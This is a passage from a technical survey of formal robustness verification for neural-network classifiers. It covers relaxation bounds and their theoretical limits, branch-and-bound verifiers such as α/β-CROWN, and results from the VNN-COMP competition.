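| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 23.27% | 42% |

At a radius of 0.4, the attack missed 976 vulnerable images. Of the images for which the verifier returned "unknown" and the attack failed, about two in five were vulnerable.

The attack was projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point in the neighbourhood and follows the gradient. It succeeds only if the gradient leads from that point to a counterexample. When the nearest counterexample is close to the edge of the neighbourhood, usually few starting points work, and Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell sharply in these cases. More random starts would presumably find some of the missed counterexamples. But Tjeng and colleagues also point out that somebody could make a network falsely appear robust under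 attack by training it so that its counterexamples lie just inside the permitted radius.

### Networks trained for something else

These brackets were fairly narrow at small radii because the networks suited the verifier. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, asked what happens when the network and the verifier don't match. They also proposed a tighter bound. It starts from the fact that y = max(0, x) is equivalent to three conditions:

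y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y(y − x) = 0.

The last condition contains products, which a linear program cannot handle. The method therefore gives each product of two quantities its own variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. The products from any real run of the network meet this requirement, but so do some combinations that no run could produce, so the method is still a relaxation.

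The matrix helps because it links neurons to each other. In DeepPoly's small example, a neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3. Solving the semidefinite program by hand gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The triangle is never looser than the semidefinite bound for a single ReLU, so the gain comes from treating the two neurons together. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the difference can become large. For a layer with n inputs, n neurons and random weights of 1 or −1, the linear bound on the sum of the outputs is at least n²/2, while the semidefinite bound almost always grows no faster than n√n.

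They then tried several certificates on three digit networks, using the same 1,000 test images and a radius of 0.1. These are the shares of images left without a certificate:

| Certificate | Network trained for the gradient bound | Network trained for the linear bound | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | – |
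| *Error found by attack* | *15%* | *18%* | *9%* |

The gradient bound, an older method by the same group, calculates an upper limit on how fast the scores can change and works only on networks with one hidden layer. The gradient and linear bounds each did reasonably well on the network trained for them but proved almost nothing on the others. On the adversarially trained network, the linear method returned "unknown" for every image, while the semidefinite method proved 82 percent of them robust, so at least 82 percent of the "unknowns" were due to the linear bound and not the network.

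The linear figures may overstate the problem. On the adversarially trained network, Raghunathan and colleagues computed the ranges of the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic, and tighter ranges would have helped the linear method. Later tests on what appears to be the first network left about 60 percent of images unproved with a linear bound, instead of 97 percent, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

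Raghunathan and colleagues also measured how close the attack came to succeeding. Its best attempt left the correct class ahead by an average of 4.5 on images with a semidefinite certificate, but by only 1.2 on those without one, so some of the remaining "unknowns" may be violations that a stronger attack would find. The tighter semidefinite bound was slow, taking about 25 minutes per image compared with 5 for the linear program, and standard solvers could not handle it on large convolutional networks.

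### The best that triangles can do

Linear methods were still the only ones fast enough for most purposes. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much these methods could improve. Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepZ, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's bound all relax each ReLU at least as loosely as the triangle does, so none of them can prove more than a linear program that uses the triangle at every neuron, with the tightest ranges such programs can give.

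That program is impractical because it requires solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron and every image. Salman and colleagues ran it on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total. The results below are for digit-classification networks with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The last three columns give the share of test images that each method failed to prove robust.

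| Training and radius | Error found by attack | Mixed-integer solver, one-hour limit | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
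| Certified, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the adversarially trained network at a perturbation radius of 0.1, the fast bound leaves about 55 percent of the images undecided, and the best triangle bound settles only 10 percentage points of those. The mixed-integer solver showed that at least 27 percent of the test set is robust even though no method in this family can prove it. On the networks with certified training, that share is less than 3 percent.

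The main result of this work is that the attack's estimate of the robustness radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on the ordinary and adversarially trained digit networks. This result deserves less weight because it comes from ten images and the attack gives only an upper bound on the true radius. Tjeng and colleagues provided stronger evidence by computing exact radii for 100 images on two very small networks, where the best incomplete verifier certified less than half of the true radius.

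Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, but noted that some applications don't need tight bounds. They also noted that training may still produce networks on which loose bounds are accurate enough, and their table supports this.

### Why some of the gap cannot close

Theorists have since asked whether the right network could make these methods exact. For interval arithmetic, three points on a line are enough to cause trouble. Place them at −2, 0 and 2, and ask for a network with a negative output at the outer two and a positive output at the middle one. The network

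f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

does this, and around each point the sign stays correct up to a distance of 1, halfway to the next point. But interval arithmetic on the range from −r to r gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. It can therefore prove the middle point robust only for r below 0.5.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no ReLU network of any shape avoids the problem completely. If a network is robust right up to the halfway marks, −1 and 1, its output changes sign at both points and so must be 0 there. They show that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, there is an interval strictly between them for which the bounds from interval arithmetic include that output. Here the output is 0, so interval arithmetic cannot prove that the network is positive on that interval, even though the network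 is positive there.

Mirman and colleagues present this as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of trained networks. That seems too strong, because their theorem requires a proof at every distance up to the halfway mark. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) restates an earlier theorem that for any continuous function and any error, however small, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within that error. A suitable network therefore exists if the proof is required at a distance of 0.99 instead of at every distance below 1, though training may not find it. Networks with just one hidden layer face stricter limits, and none works at a distance of 0.5 for nine or more points that alternate in this way.

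Triangles do better than intervals on functions of one input. Baader and colleagues show that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a ReLU network that triangles bound exactly, which is not true of intervals. With two inputs, triangles fail on something as simple as max(x, y). One can write it as y + ReLU(x − y). For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

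which reaches 1.5, although the larger of two numbers below 1 is never above 1. Baader and colleagues prove that rewriting the network cannot fix this. They take any finite ReLU network for max and zoom in on a point where x = y, until the only neurons that still change state do so along the line x = y. In that small region they can replace the whole network with the one-neuron version without loosening the bounds, and the one-neuron version is inexact. The failure is rather embarrassing, because max rises with both inputs, so evaluating it at the top corner of the box gives the right answer immediately.

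The triangle fails here because it considers only the difference x − y. A relaxation that also takes y into account can use x ≤ 1 to get ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which gives an exact bound of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens single neurons in a similar way, by considering their inputs jointly, and reports that its fast algorithm did better in experiments than the best possible triangle method. Salman's barrier therefore limits the methods it covers, but not all relaxations.

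Multi-neuron relaxations treat several ReLUs in a layer together. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove that even the tightest of these is incomplete. In their example, the first layer of a network with two inputs has two neurons with outputs u₁ and u₂. Some inputs produce the pair (2, 0) and others produce (0, 2), but none produces (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that occurs. A convex set that contains two points also contains the point halfway between them, so every convex relaxation of the first layer must include (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove a true property such as "the output is at least 0.5". Scaling up the output weights increases the error by the same factor, so the error can be arbitrarily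 large.

Considering several layers at once doesn't remove the problem either, as long as the relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their input on unchanged, until the two parts of the network that need to be considered together are too far apart for the relaxation to cover both. They formalised all their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

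They also showed that every continuous piecewise linear function, including max, has some network that the tightest layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. A verifier can't use their general construction, because it adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, which the verifier would need to know already. Splitting the input into enough pieces also restores completeness. These theorems all concern specially built networks or exactness on every box, so they don't predict how many "unknowns" a trained classifier will produce, and the measurements are a better guide to that number.

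### Is a timeout any better?

An exact solver with a time limit also leaves queries unresolved. Tjeng and colleagues write that complete verifiers with a time limit "behave like incomplete verifiers", but add that users can settle more queries by extending the limit.

Salman's results support them. On the adversarially trained network at 0.1, the mixed-integer solver with its one-hour limit left 34 percent of images unproved, compared with 62 percent for the best triangle bound. The solver might have proved more images with more time, but the triangle bound had already reached its optimum.

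The argument is weaker on the network that Raghunathan's group had trained for the gradient bound. Tjeng's exact solver reached its 20-minute limit on about 16 percent of the images and left 31 percent unproved, while the semidefinite bound left 20 percent of its sample of 1,000 unproved. Even the older gradient bound certified 372 images on which the exact solver had timed out. So a complete verifier can be less informative than an incomplete one within any time limit an engineer would accept.

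The choice of solver also matters. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the commercial solver Gurobi with the free solver GLPK, they could only narrow the error of Wong and Kolter's network to between 3.50 and 7.30 percent. The attack and the fast certificate, neither of which can settle every query, had already narrowed it to between 4.11 and 5.82 percent.

A complete verifier can settle more images if given more time, but because running times can grow exponentially, a limit ten times as long may settle only a few more. Changing the network can take less computation. When Tjeng and colleagues set most of the smallest weights in the gradient-bound network to zero, timeouts fell from 16 to 3 percent of images, while ordinary error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent. The proofs then apply only to the altered network.

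### When "unknown" only makes the result worse

Some programs that use a verifier can continue when it returns "unknown". One is VeriX, which Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022, *VERIX*) developed to explain a network's predictions. It looks for a small set of input features, such as pixels, that are enough to fix the prediction. If those features stay the same, changing the others by up to ε each cannot alter the prediction.

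VeriX goes through the features one at a time and keeps a list of those it has found irrelevant. For each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the prediction stays the same when that feature and everything on the list may change together. If the verifier proves this, VeriX adds the feature to the list. Otherwise, it adds the feature to the explanation.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an input of nine features, where the explanation consists of features 4, 5 and 8. The verifier checks feature 9 last and proves it irrelevant. If an incomplete verifier had returned "unknown" instead, feature 9 would have been added to the explanation unnecessarily. The guarantee would still hold, because the verifier had already proved that the other five features can change together without affecting the prediction. A false "proved" would have been much worse, since the explanation could then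 have left out a feature that matters. Wu and colleagues therefore require the verifier to be sound.

An "unknown" earlier in the sequence has less predictable effects. It keeps one feature off the irrelevant list, which makes the later checks easier to pass, so the final explanation can occasionally be smaller. But VeriX no longer guarantees that every feature in the explanation is needed.

Incomplete verifiers can also leave VeriX users without counterexamples. When a complete verifier rejects a feature, it returns a changed input that gets a different prediction, which VeriX shows the user as an example of what would have changed the network's answer. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" for feature 4, the explanation still includes that feature, but the user gets no example and can't tell whether or how changing it would affect the prediction.

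## Branch-and-bound restores completeness, 2017 to 2022

A verifier whose bound is too loose to settle a query can split the query into smaller cases, bound each one, and keep splitting those whose bounds are still too loose. This method, called branch-and-bound, dates back to 1960 in optimisation. It turned incomplete verifiers into components of complete ones. By 2021, one of the fastest complete verifiers used most of its computation for CROWN-style linear bounds, which people had adopted in 2018 because complete verifiers were too slow.

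### The algorithm

Rudy Bunel and colleagues showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch-and-bound. Suppose the query is whether an output expression g stays at or below a threshold c on the whole input set. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start a list of unsettled cases that contains only the original query.
2. Take a case off the list and split it in two.
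3. For each half, compute a guaranteed upper bound on g. If the bound is at most c, the property holds there, so drop that half.
4. Run the network on one or more inputs from each remaining half. If g exceeds c on any of them, stop and report a counterexample.
5. Put the remaining halves on the list and return to step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds everywhere.

Counterexamples come only from step 4, because a high upper bound may just be loose. Bunel and colleagues tried random inputs. In the longer version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, they also tried the input that maximizes the relaxed problem. That input is a sensible candidate, but the real network's output there may be much lower, so the verifier still has to compute it.

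The designer of a branch-and-bound verifier has to choose how to bound a case, what to split and which case to take next. Reluplex's repairs amount to a search for counterexamples, and it uses its count of repairs to choose which neuron to split. Planet has no rule for choosing a neuron, and reports a counterexample only after choosing a state for every neuron. Neither solver gives priority to any particular case, whereas Bunel and colleagues took the case with the worst bound first.

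### Splitting the example

For h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1, the best linear upper bound was 1/2, which is too high to prove property B (h is at most 0.25). Splitting on the neuron ReLU(x), as Reluplex did, proves B. When x ≥ 0, h(x) = −x, and when x ≤ 0, h(x) = 0, so the upper bound is 0 in both cases.

The split also gives a counterexample to C, the property that h is at most −0.5. When x ≥ 0, the formula −x is highest at x = 0, and running the network on that input produces an h above −0.5.

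Splitting on ReLU(2x) works less well. If the verifier keeps the old range for the other neuron, it still bounds ReLU(x) by the line (x + 1)/2, which equals 1/2 at x = 0. Both halves include x = 0, so neither has a bound below 1/2 and the verifier has to split again. Recomputing every neuron's range after each split would avoid this, but it takes a lot of time on a large network.

Bunel and colleagues developed a rule called BaBSR for choosing which neuron to split. It estimates how much the bound would improve if each unstable neuron became exact, and it computes all the estimates in a single backward pass. When the biases (the added constants) are zero, as in h, a neuron scores zero if the bound uses its lower line. If the bound uses its upper line, the score is the absolute value of the neuron's weight in the output formula times −ul/(u − l), the height of that line at zero. In h, ReLU(x)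 scores 1/2 and ReLU(2x) scores 0, so the rule picks ReLU(x), and splitting it once settles B.

### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also split the input set. Interval arithmetic then proves B for h with four pieces: [−1, 0], [0, 1/4], [1/4, 1/2] and [1/2, 1]. The upper bounds it computes on these pieces are 0, 1/4, 0 and 0. This takes three splits, whereas linear bounds needed one.

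The difference is more serious when the threshold is exactly 0. The property "h is at most 0" is true, and splitting on ReLU(x) proves it at once. But on any input piece from 0 to b, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of b, which is above 0 no matter how small b is, so a search that splits the input never ends. Splitting neurons avoids this because a network has finitely many neurons.

ReluVal, introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), bounds a network's output by passing formulas in terms of the inputs through the network, instead of plain ranges. If the resulting bound is too loose to prove the property, ReluVal uses gradients to choose which input's range to split in half. Liu and colleagues describe this as symbolic reachability analysis combined with iterative interval refinement. Its developers, Shiqi Wang and others, found it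 200 times faster on average than the solver-based tools of the time.

The same group's next tool, Neurify, splits neurons. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that ReluVal could replace a formula with plain numbers at an unstable neuron, which loses the connection to the inputs. Neurify uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin, which keeps part of that connection. On average, this removed about 60 percent more of the overestimation than ReluVal did. Neurify also calls a linear-programming solver to bound the cases.

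Singh and others took a different approach in 2019 with RefineZono, which ran a zonotope analysis and used exact solving only to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. A tighter range for one neuron improves every bound that depends on it.

### On small networks, tight bounds paid off

Bunel and colleagues compared the exact solvers with several of their own on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex settled 79 percent within its two-hour limit. Their best method, BaBSB, settled 98 percent within one hour, and reached Reluplex's 79 percent about a hundred times faster. (Part of that may come from the software underneath, since BaBSB used the commercial solver Gurobi and Reluplex used the free GLPK.)

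BaBSB was much slower on each individual case. On a subset of 20 properties, these were the average times:

| Method | What it splits | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | neurons | 0.0015 s |
| Reluplex | neurons | 0.30 s |
| reluBaB | neurons | 1.69 s |
| BaBSB | inputs | 1.81 s |

reluBaB uses the same triangles as Planet and splits neurons in the same way, but it solves linear programs to recompute every neuron's range after each split. It did much better than Planet, so the extra thousandfold cost per case was worth paying. BaBSB also recomputes the ranges. To choose an input to halve, it tries each one and compares the results using Wong and Kolter's fast bound. That bound is loose, but it was good enough to pick promising splits, and it cut the number of cases to about a tenth.

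These networks have only five inputs. On image classifiers, trying every input or recomputing every range takes too long. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports a test on digit classifiers, using properties that a mixed-integer solver could settle within 100 seconds. In the same time, reluBaB, Planet, Reluplex and Neurify settled none of them. BaBSR did best. It keeps rougher ranges and solves only one linear program per case, to bound the output.

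On the larger classifier, which had 4,804 ReLUs, solving one linear program still took more than two seconds, so the method could check fewer than 1,800 cases in an hour. Bunel and colleagues identified these linear programs as the main bottleneck.

### Weak bounds, hundreds at a time

In *Fast and Complete*, Kaidi Xu and colleagues replaced most of the linear programs with CROWN-style back-substitution to bound each case. Most people had considered these bounds too loose for complete verification. Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics card can do for several hundred cases at once, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on such hardware.

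To tighten them, Xu and colleagues made the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line adjustable. Since any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any point without losing soundness. For h, gradient steps lower the slope a for ReLU(2x) from 1, which CROWN uses, towards 1/4, the value that proves property A. Later papers call this method α-CROWN, after the usual symbol for the slopes.

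Optimised slopes can give a tighter bound than a linear program. A linear program needs a fixed range for every hidden neuron to define the triangles, and treating those ranges as variables would make the problem non-linear. In back-substitution, the ranges depend on slopes in earlier layers, so the gradient steps can tighten them too. The barrier that Salman and colleagues described still holds, because their best triangle bound already uses the tightest ranges that linear programs can find, whereas most complete verifiers used much looser ones.

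The tests used three photograph classifiers called Base, Wide and Deep, with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. Each query asked whether a small change to an image could make the network prefer one particular wrong class. Xu and colleagues also switched off each half of the method in turn. These are average times in seconds, with a limit of one hour per query:

| Queries | BaBSR, linear programs | Batches, fixed slopes | Optimised slopes, no batches | Both |
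|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,013 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

The share of queries that timed out fell from 50 to 8.5 percent on Wide and from 54 to 1.6 percent on Deep. Another method for graphics cards, by Bunel and others, did about as well on the hard Base queries but took nearly three times as long on Deep.

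With fixed slopes, the method was slightly slower than BaBSR on every set, even though it ran many weak bounds in parallel. The example suggests why. After a split on ReLU(x), the formula for the case x ≥ 0 is x − 2ax. If the verifier maximizes this over the whole interval from −1 to 1, it gets |1 − 2a|. This is 1 when the slope a is 0 or 1, so the split doesn't improve on DeepPoly's original bound. With a = 1/2 it is 0, which is exact.

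Nor did the gain come only from the graphics card, since the full method also beat BaBSR on a single processor core.

### What these bounds overlook

In that calculation, the verifier took the maximum over the whole interval even though the case contained only x ≥ 0. *Fast and Complete* shows that bounding cases this way makes the search incomplete, because even splitting every neuron may not settle the query. Some earlier researchers had assumed that branch-and-bound would be complete with any sound bound.

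The proof uses the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which always outputs 0. The same trouble appears in h. Suppose the verifier has split both neurons. It replaces each one with its input or with zero, then bounds the resulting formula over the whole interval:

| Case | Formula | Upper bound computed | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 and 2x ≥ 0 | −x | 1 | 0 |
| x < 0 and 2x < 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0 and 2x < 0 | x | 1 | no such input |
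| x < 0 and 2x ≥ 0 | −2x | 2 | no such input |

There are no neurons left to split or slopes left to adjust, but three of the four bounds are still too high to prove B. Two of those cases contain no inputs, but the bounds are not enough to prove this.

Xu and colleagues address this by using a linear program as a last resort. It takes the split conditions as constraints, so it detects impossible cases. The verifier runs it only when the search appears stuck, in practice when the list reaches 12,000 unsettled cases. If the linear program settles a case, the verifier then tries the larger case it was split from, because settling that one removes a whole branch of the search.

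Their completeness proof has a small gap because it assumes that bound propagation is exact on the cases left after the linear program has removed the impossible ones. The first row of the table is a counterexample, since the case is possible but bound propagation gives 1 instead of 0. The algorithm avoids the problem by using the linear program to bound the stuck cases as well as to check that they are possible. With the constraint x ≥ 0, the linear program finds the correct maximum of 0.

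### Adding the splits to the bound

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the split conditions without a linear-programming solver. In the case x ≥ 0, CROWN's slope of 1 gives h(x) ≤ −x, whose maximum over the interval is 1, at x = −1. That input is outside the case. For every input inside it, x is at least 0, so adding βx to the right-hand side, for any β ≥ 0, keeps the inequality true:

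h(x) ≤ −x + βx.

Setting β = 1 makes the right-hand side 0 everywhere, which proves B for this case. The multiplier β penalises inputs that violate the split, so the verifier can still take the maximum over the whole interval, which is easy to compute.

For a general network, Wang and colleagues write the property as f(x) > 0, where f is the threshold minus g. They need a lower bound on f, and theirs is

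min f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x in the box of (v + Pβ)·x + q·β + d ].

The minimum on the left covers only inputs that satisfy the splits, while the one on the right covers the whole box. Here v and d are the coefficients and constant of the ordinary CROWN bound, and β has one entry for each split neuron. P and q come from the network's weights and from the lines around its neurons. Setting β to zero gives CROWN again. If the box allows each input to move by at most ε from x₀, the inner minimum needs no solver, because it equals

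(v + Pβ)·x₀ − ε‖v + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + d,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Gradient steps then adjust the multipliers and the slopes together. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so stopping early is safe here too. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the neurons' ranges held fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the same bound as the linear program with split constraints.

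The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. If one split requires x ≥ 0.1 and another requires x ≤ −0.1, the terms added to an upper bound are β(x − 0.1) and β(−0.1 − x), which sum to −0.2β. Raising β can therefore push the bound below any threshold, at which point the verifier drops the case.

### Why the search is complete, and what that is worth

As in Reluplex's completeness proof, fixing the state of every unstable neuron makes the network affine and turns each case into a linear program. Beta-CROWN's bound is then a concave function of β, with no slopes left to choose. Any local maximum of a concave function is also global, so gradient steps with a suitable search over step sizes approach the exact answer, or push the bound past the threshold if the case is impossible. The search therefore settles every case, which makes it complete.

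With n unstable neurons, there may be 2ⁿ such cases. Tjeng and colleagues found about 121 unstable neurons on a typical image, which could mean more than 10³⁶ cases. Wang and colleagues say that in most real uses the verifier either finishes or runs out of time before it has split every unstable neuron. Their algorithm also stops if the list of cases fills the available memory. The guarantee covers ReLU networks and is hard to extend to activation functions that are not piecewise linear, because splitting a smooth curve never makes it linear.

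The completeness proof therefore describes a search that almost never happens. The number of queries that branch-and-bound settles in an hour is a more useful measure.

### Many cheap cases against a few expensive ones

Wang and colleagues answered this for 100 properties on each of the three photograph classifiers. The averages include queries that ran out of time.

| Network | Method | Time | Cases | Timeouts |
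|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Base | Fast and Complete | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Base | Beta-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | BaBSR | 2,871 s | 813 | 49% |
| Wide | Fast and Complete | 496 s | 80,520 | 9% |
| Wide | Beta-CROWN | 78 s | 116,913 | 2% |
| Deep | BaBSR | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Deep | Fast and Complete | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| Deep | Beta-CROWN | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

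On Base, BaBSR spent about 2.3 seconds per case, roughly 4,000 times as long as Beta-CROWN, which spent about 0.0006 seconds. Beta-CROWN could therefore examine 200 times as many cases in a twentieth of the time. The methods ran on different machines, and BaBSR had no graphics card, so the difference comes from the hardware as well as the algorithms.

Some of the speed came from accepting looser bounds. Beta-CROWN can recompute the ranges of all the hidden neurons for every case, but Wang and colleagues found this too slow. They computed the ranges once at the start, then updated only those of the split neurons. Each bound was weaker, but the verifier processed many more cases, and on most networks it did better overall.

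On the Deep network, by contrast, Beta-CROWN needed only 41 cases on average, fewer than BaBSR, so its advantage came mainly from good bounds and good choices of which neuron to split. The choice of neuron mattered on Base as well. The figures above use a newer rule that computes an actual bound for each of the most promising candidates before choosing one. With BaBSR's older rule, Beta-CROWN took 226 seconds on Base instead of 118 and examined more than twice as many cases.

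In the earlier ACAS Xu results, by contrast, BaBSB beat Planet even though it took much longer on each case. A looser but faster bound reduces total time only if the time it saves per case exceeds the time spent on the extra cases. On a network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, recomputing tight ranges takes a second or two and removes most of the search. On networks with thousands of ReLUs, the same work takes much longer, while a graphics card can compute loose bounds in almost no time. Even then, Xu's test with fixed slopes shows that a bound can be too loose for any realistic number of cases to make up for it.

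### Stopping a complete verifier early

When a search runs out of time, the worst bound among the remaining cases is still a valid bound for the whole query. A complete verifier with a short time limit is therefore also a sound incomplete one. Wang and colleagues compared Beta-CROWN in this role with methods that rely on a tighter relaxation instead of a search. The networks had gone through adversarial training, and the test used 200 images for each. These are the shares of images that each method proved robust:

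| Network | CROWN | Semidefinite bound | Multi-neuron relaxation | Beta-CROWN | Upper limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 65.0% |

The semidefinite bound took more than 20 hours per image, while Beta-CROWN averaged between 6 and 32 seconds on these three networks. The barrier that limits all single-neuron relaxations still applies to each case, but splitting lets Beta-CROWN prove properties that no such relaxation can prove in one pass.

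This weakens the objection that incomplete verifiers are useful only on networks trained to suit them. On the digit network, CROWN alone left almost every image unproved, but a search built on the same kind of bound left only 6 percent undecided, with neither a proof nor a counterexample. On the larger photograph network, the search left 18.5 percent undecided. Wang and colleagues wrote that all verifiers based on branch-and-bound were still far from handling networks on the scale of ImageNet.

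## What search adds to cheap bounds: competition evidence, 2020 to 2026

Most of the comparisons so far were made by people who had built one of the tools and who chose the networks and queries themselves. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has provided a fairer test each year since 2020. Researchers and companies propose the networks and properties, and since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented machines of similar price.

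The scoring rules put a price on each kind of answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give 10 points for a proof, 10 for a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", a crash or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen right ones. If a tool has probability p of being right, answering earns it 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 15/16, or about 94 percent. Below that, "unknown" is the better answer. (The real threshold is somewhat lower for a false proof, because the tool loses points only if somebody else finds a counterexample.)

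An incomplete verifier that stops without an answer after two seconds scores zero, as does a complete verifier that runs out of time, so completeness improves a score only when it produces an answer within the time limit.

### How the rules took shape

Johnson (2020), in *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, announced plans to divide the competition into categories, possibly by whether a tool's analysis was exact ("sound and complete") or over-approximative ("sound but incomplete"). The 2020 edition instead grouped its benchmarks by network type, with one category each for fully connected ReLU networks, networks with smooth activation functions and convolutional networks (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*). Each of the eight teams used its own hardware, so nobody could compare running times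 fairly. SAIL (2020), a group at Imperial College London that entered two tools, described the event as friendly and unranked.

The plan to separate exact and over-approximative tools was still on VNN-COMP's web page for 2022, but the scored editions never adopted it. For the first scored edition, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) ranked all twelve tools together in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. DNNF could only search for counterexamples, while ERAN had both a complete and an incomplete mode. ERAN competed for third place with OVAL, a complete branch-and-bound tool, and their order depended on how the organisers corrected for start-up time and settled disagreements.

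The points have changed little since then:

| Edition | Proof | Counterexample | Unknown or timeout | Wrong answer | Bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no scores | no scores | no scores | no scores | no |
| 2021 | 10 | 10, or 1 if a simple attack also finds one | 0 | −100 | yes |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −100 | yes |
| 2023 to 2026 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −150 | no |

The rule about easy counterexamples lasted one year. Dropping it helped tools that rely on an attack, since a violation found in a fraction of a second now scores as much as a proof that takes an hour. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, removed the speed bonus, which instead helped tools that search for longer. A tool can now search until just before the time limit and score as much as one that answers at once.

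Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks. According to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark belongs to the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and to the extended track if it got fewer votes. The division has nothing to do with whether verifiers are complete.

### Search and graphics cards

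Every team used CPUs in 2020. By 2022 the top three all used GPUs and branch-and-bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN with Beta-CROWN's search, has won every scored edition of the competition. Later additions to the tool include cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove part of a relaxation without excluding anything the real network can do, and a 2023 extension of branch-and-bound beyond ReLUs to smooth functions.

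Complete verification has become much faster, as results on the ACAS Xu networks show. The competition uses 186 queries about these networks, some of which originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

### A verifier without search

In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a minimal tool called SuperSimple in the competition. It first attacks the network with projected gradient descent. If that fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and then with α-CROWN. If neither bound is good enough, it answers "unknown" rather than splitting the problem into smaller cases. Kaulen wanted to know how much a non-expert could verify with simple methods and modest computing power, and which benchmarks had become too easy to be useful.

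The regular track had 3,373 queries. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for SuperSimple and the winner:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | All settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs, which suggests that search matters mostly for finding proofs. These totals include 8 benchmarks on which SuperSimple recorded no results. On the other 16, it found 93 percent as many counterexamples (1,007 against 1,087) and 34 percent as many proofs (544 against 1,607).

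The average conceals very large differences between benchmarks:

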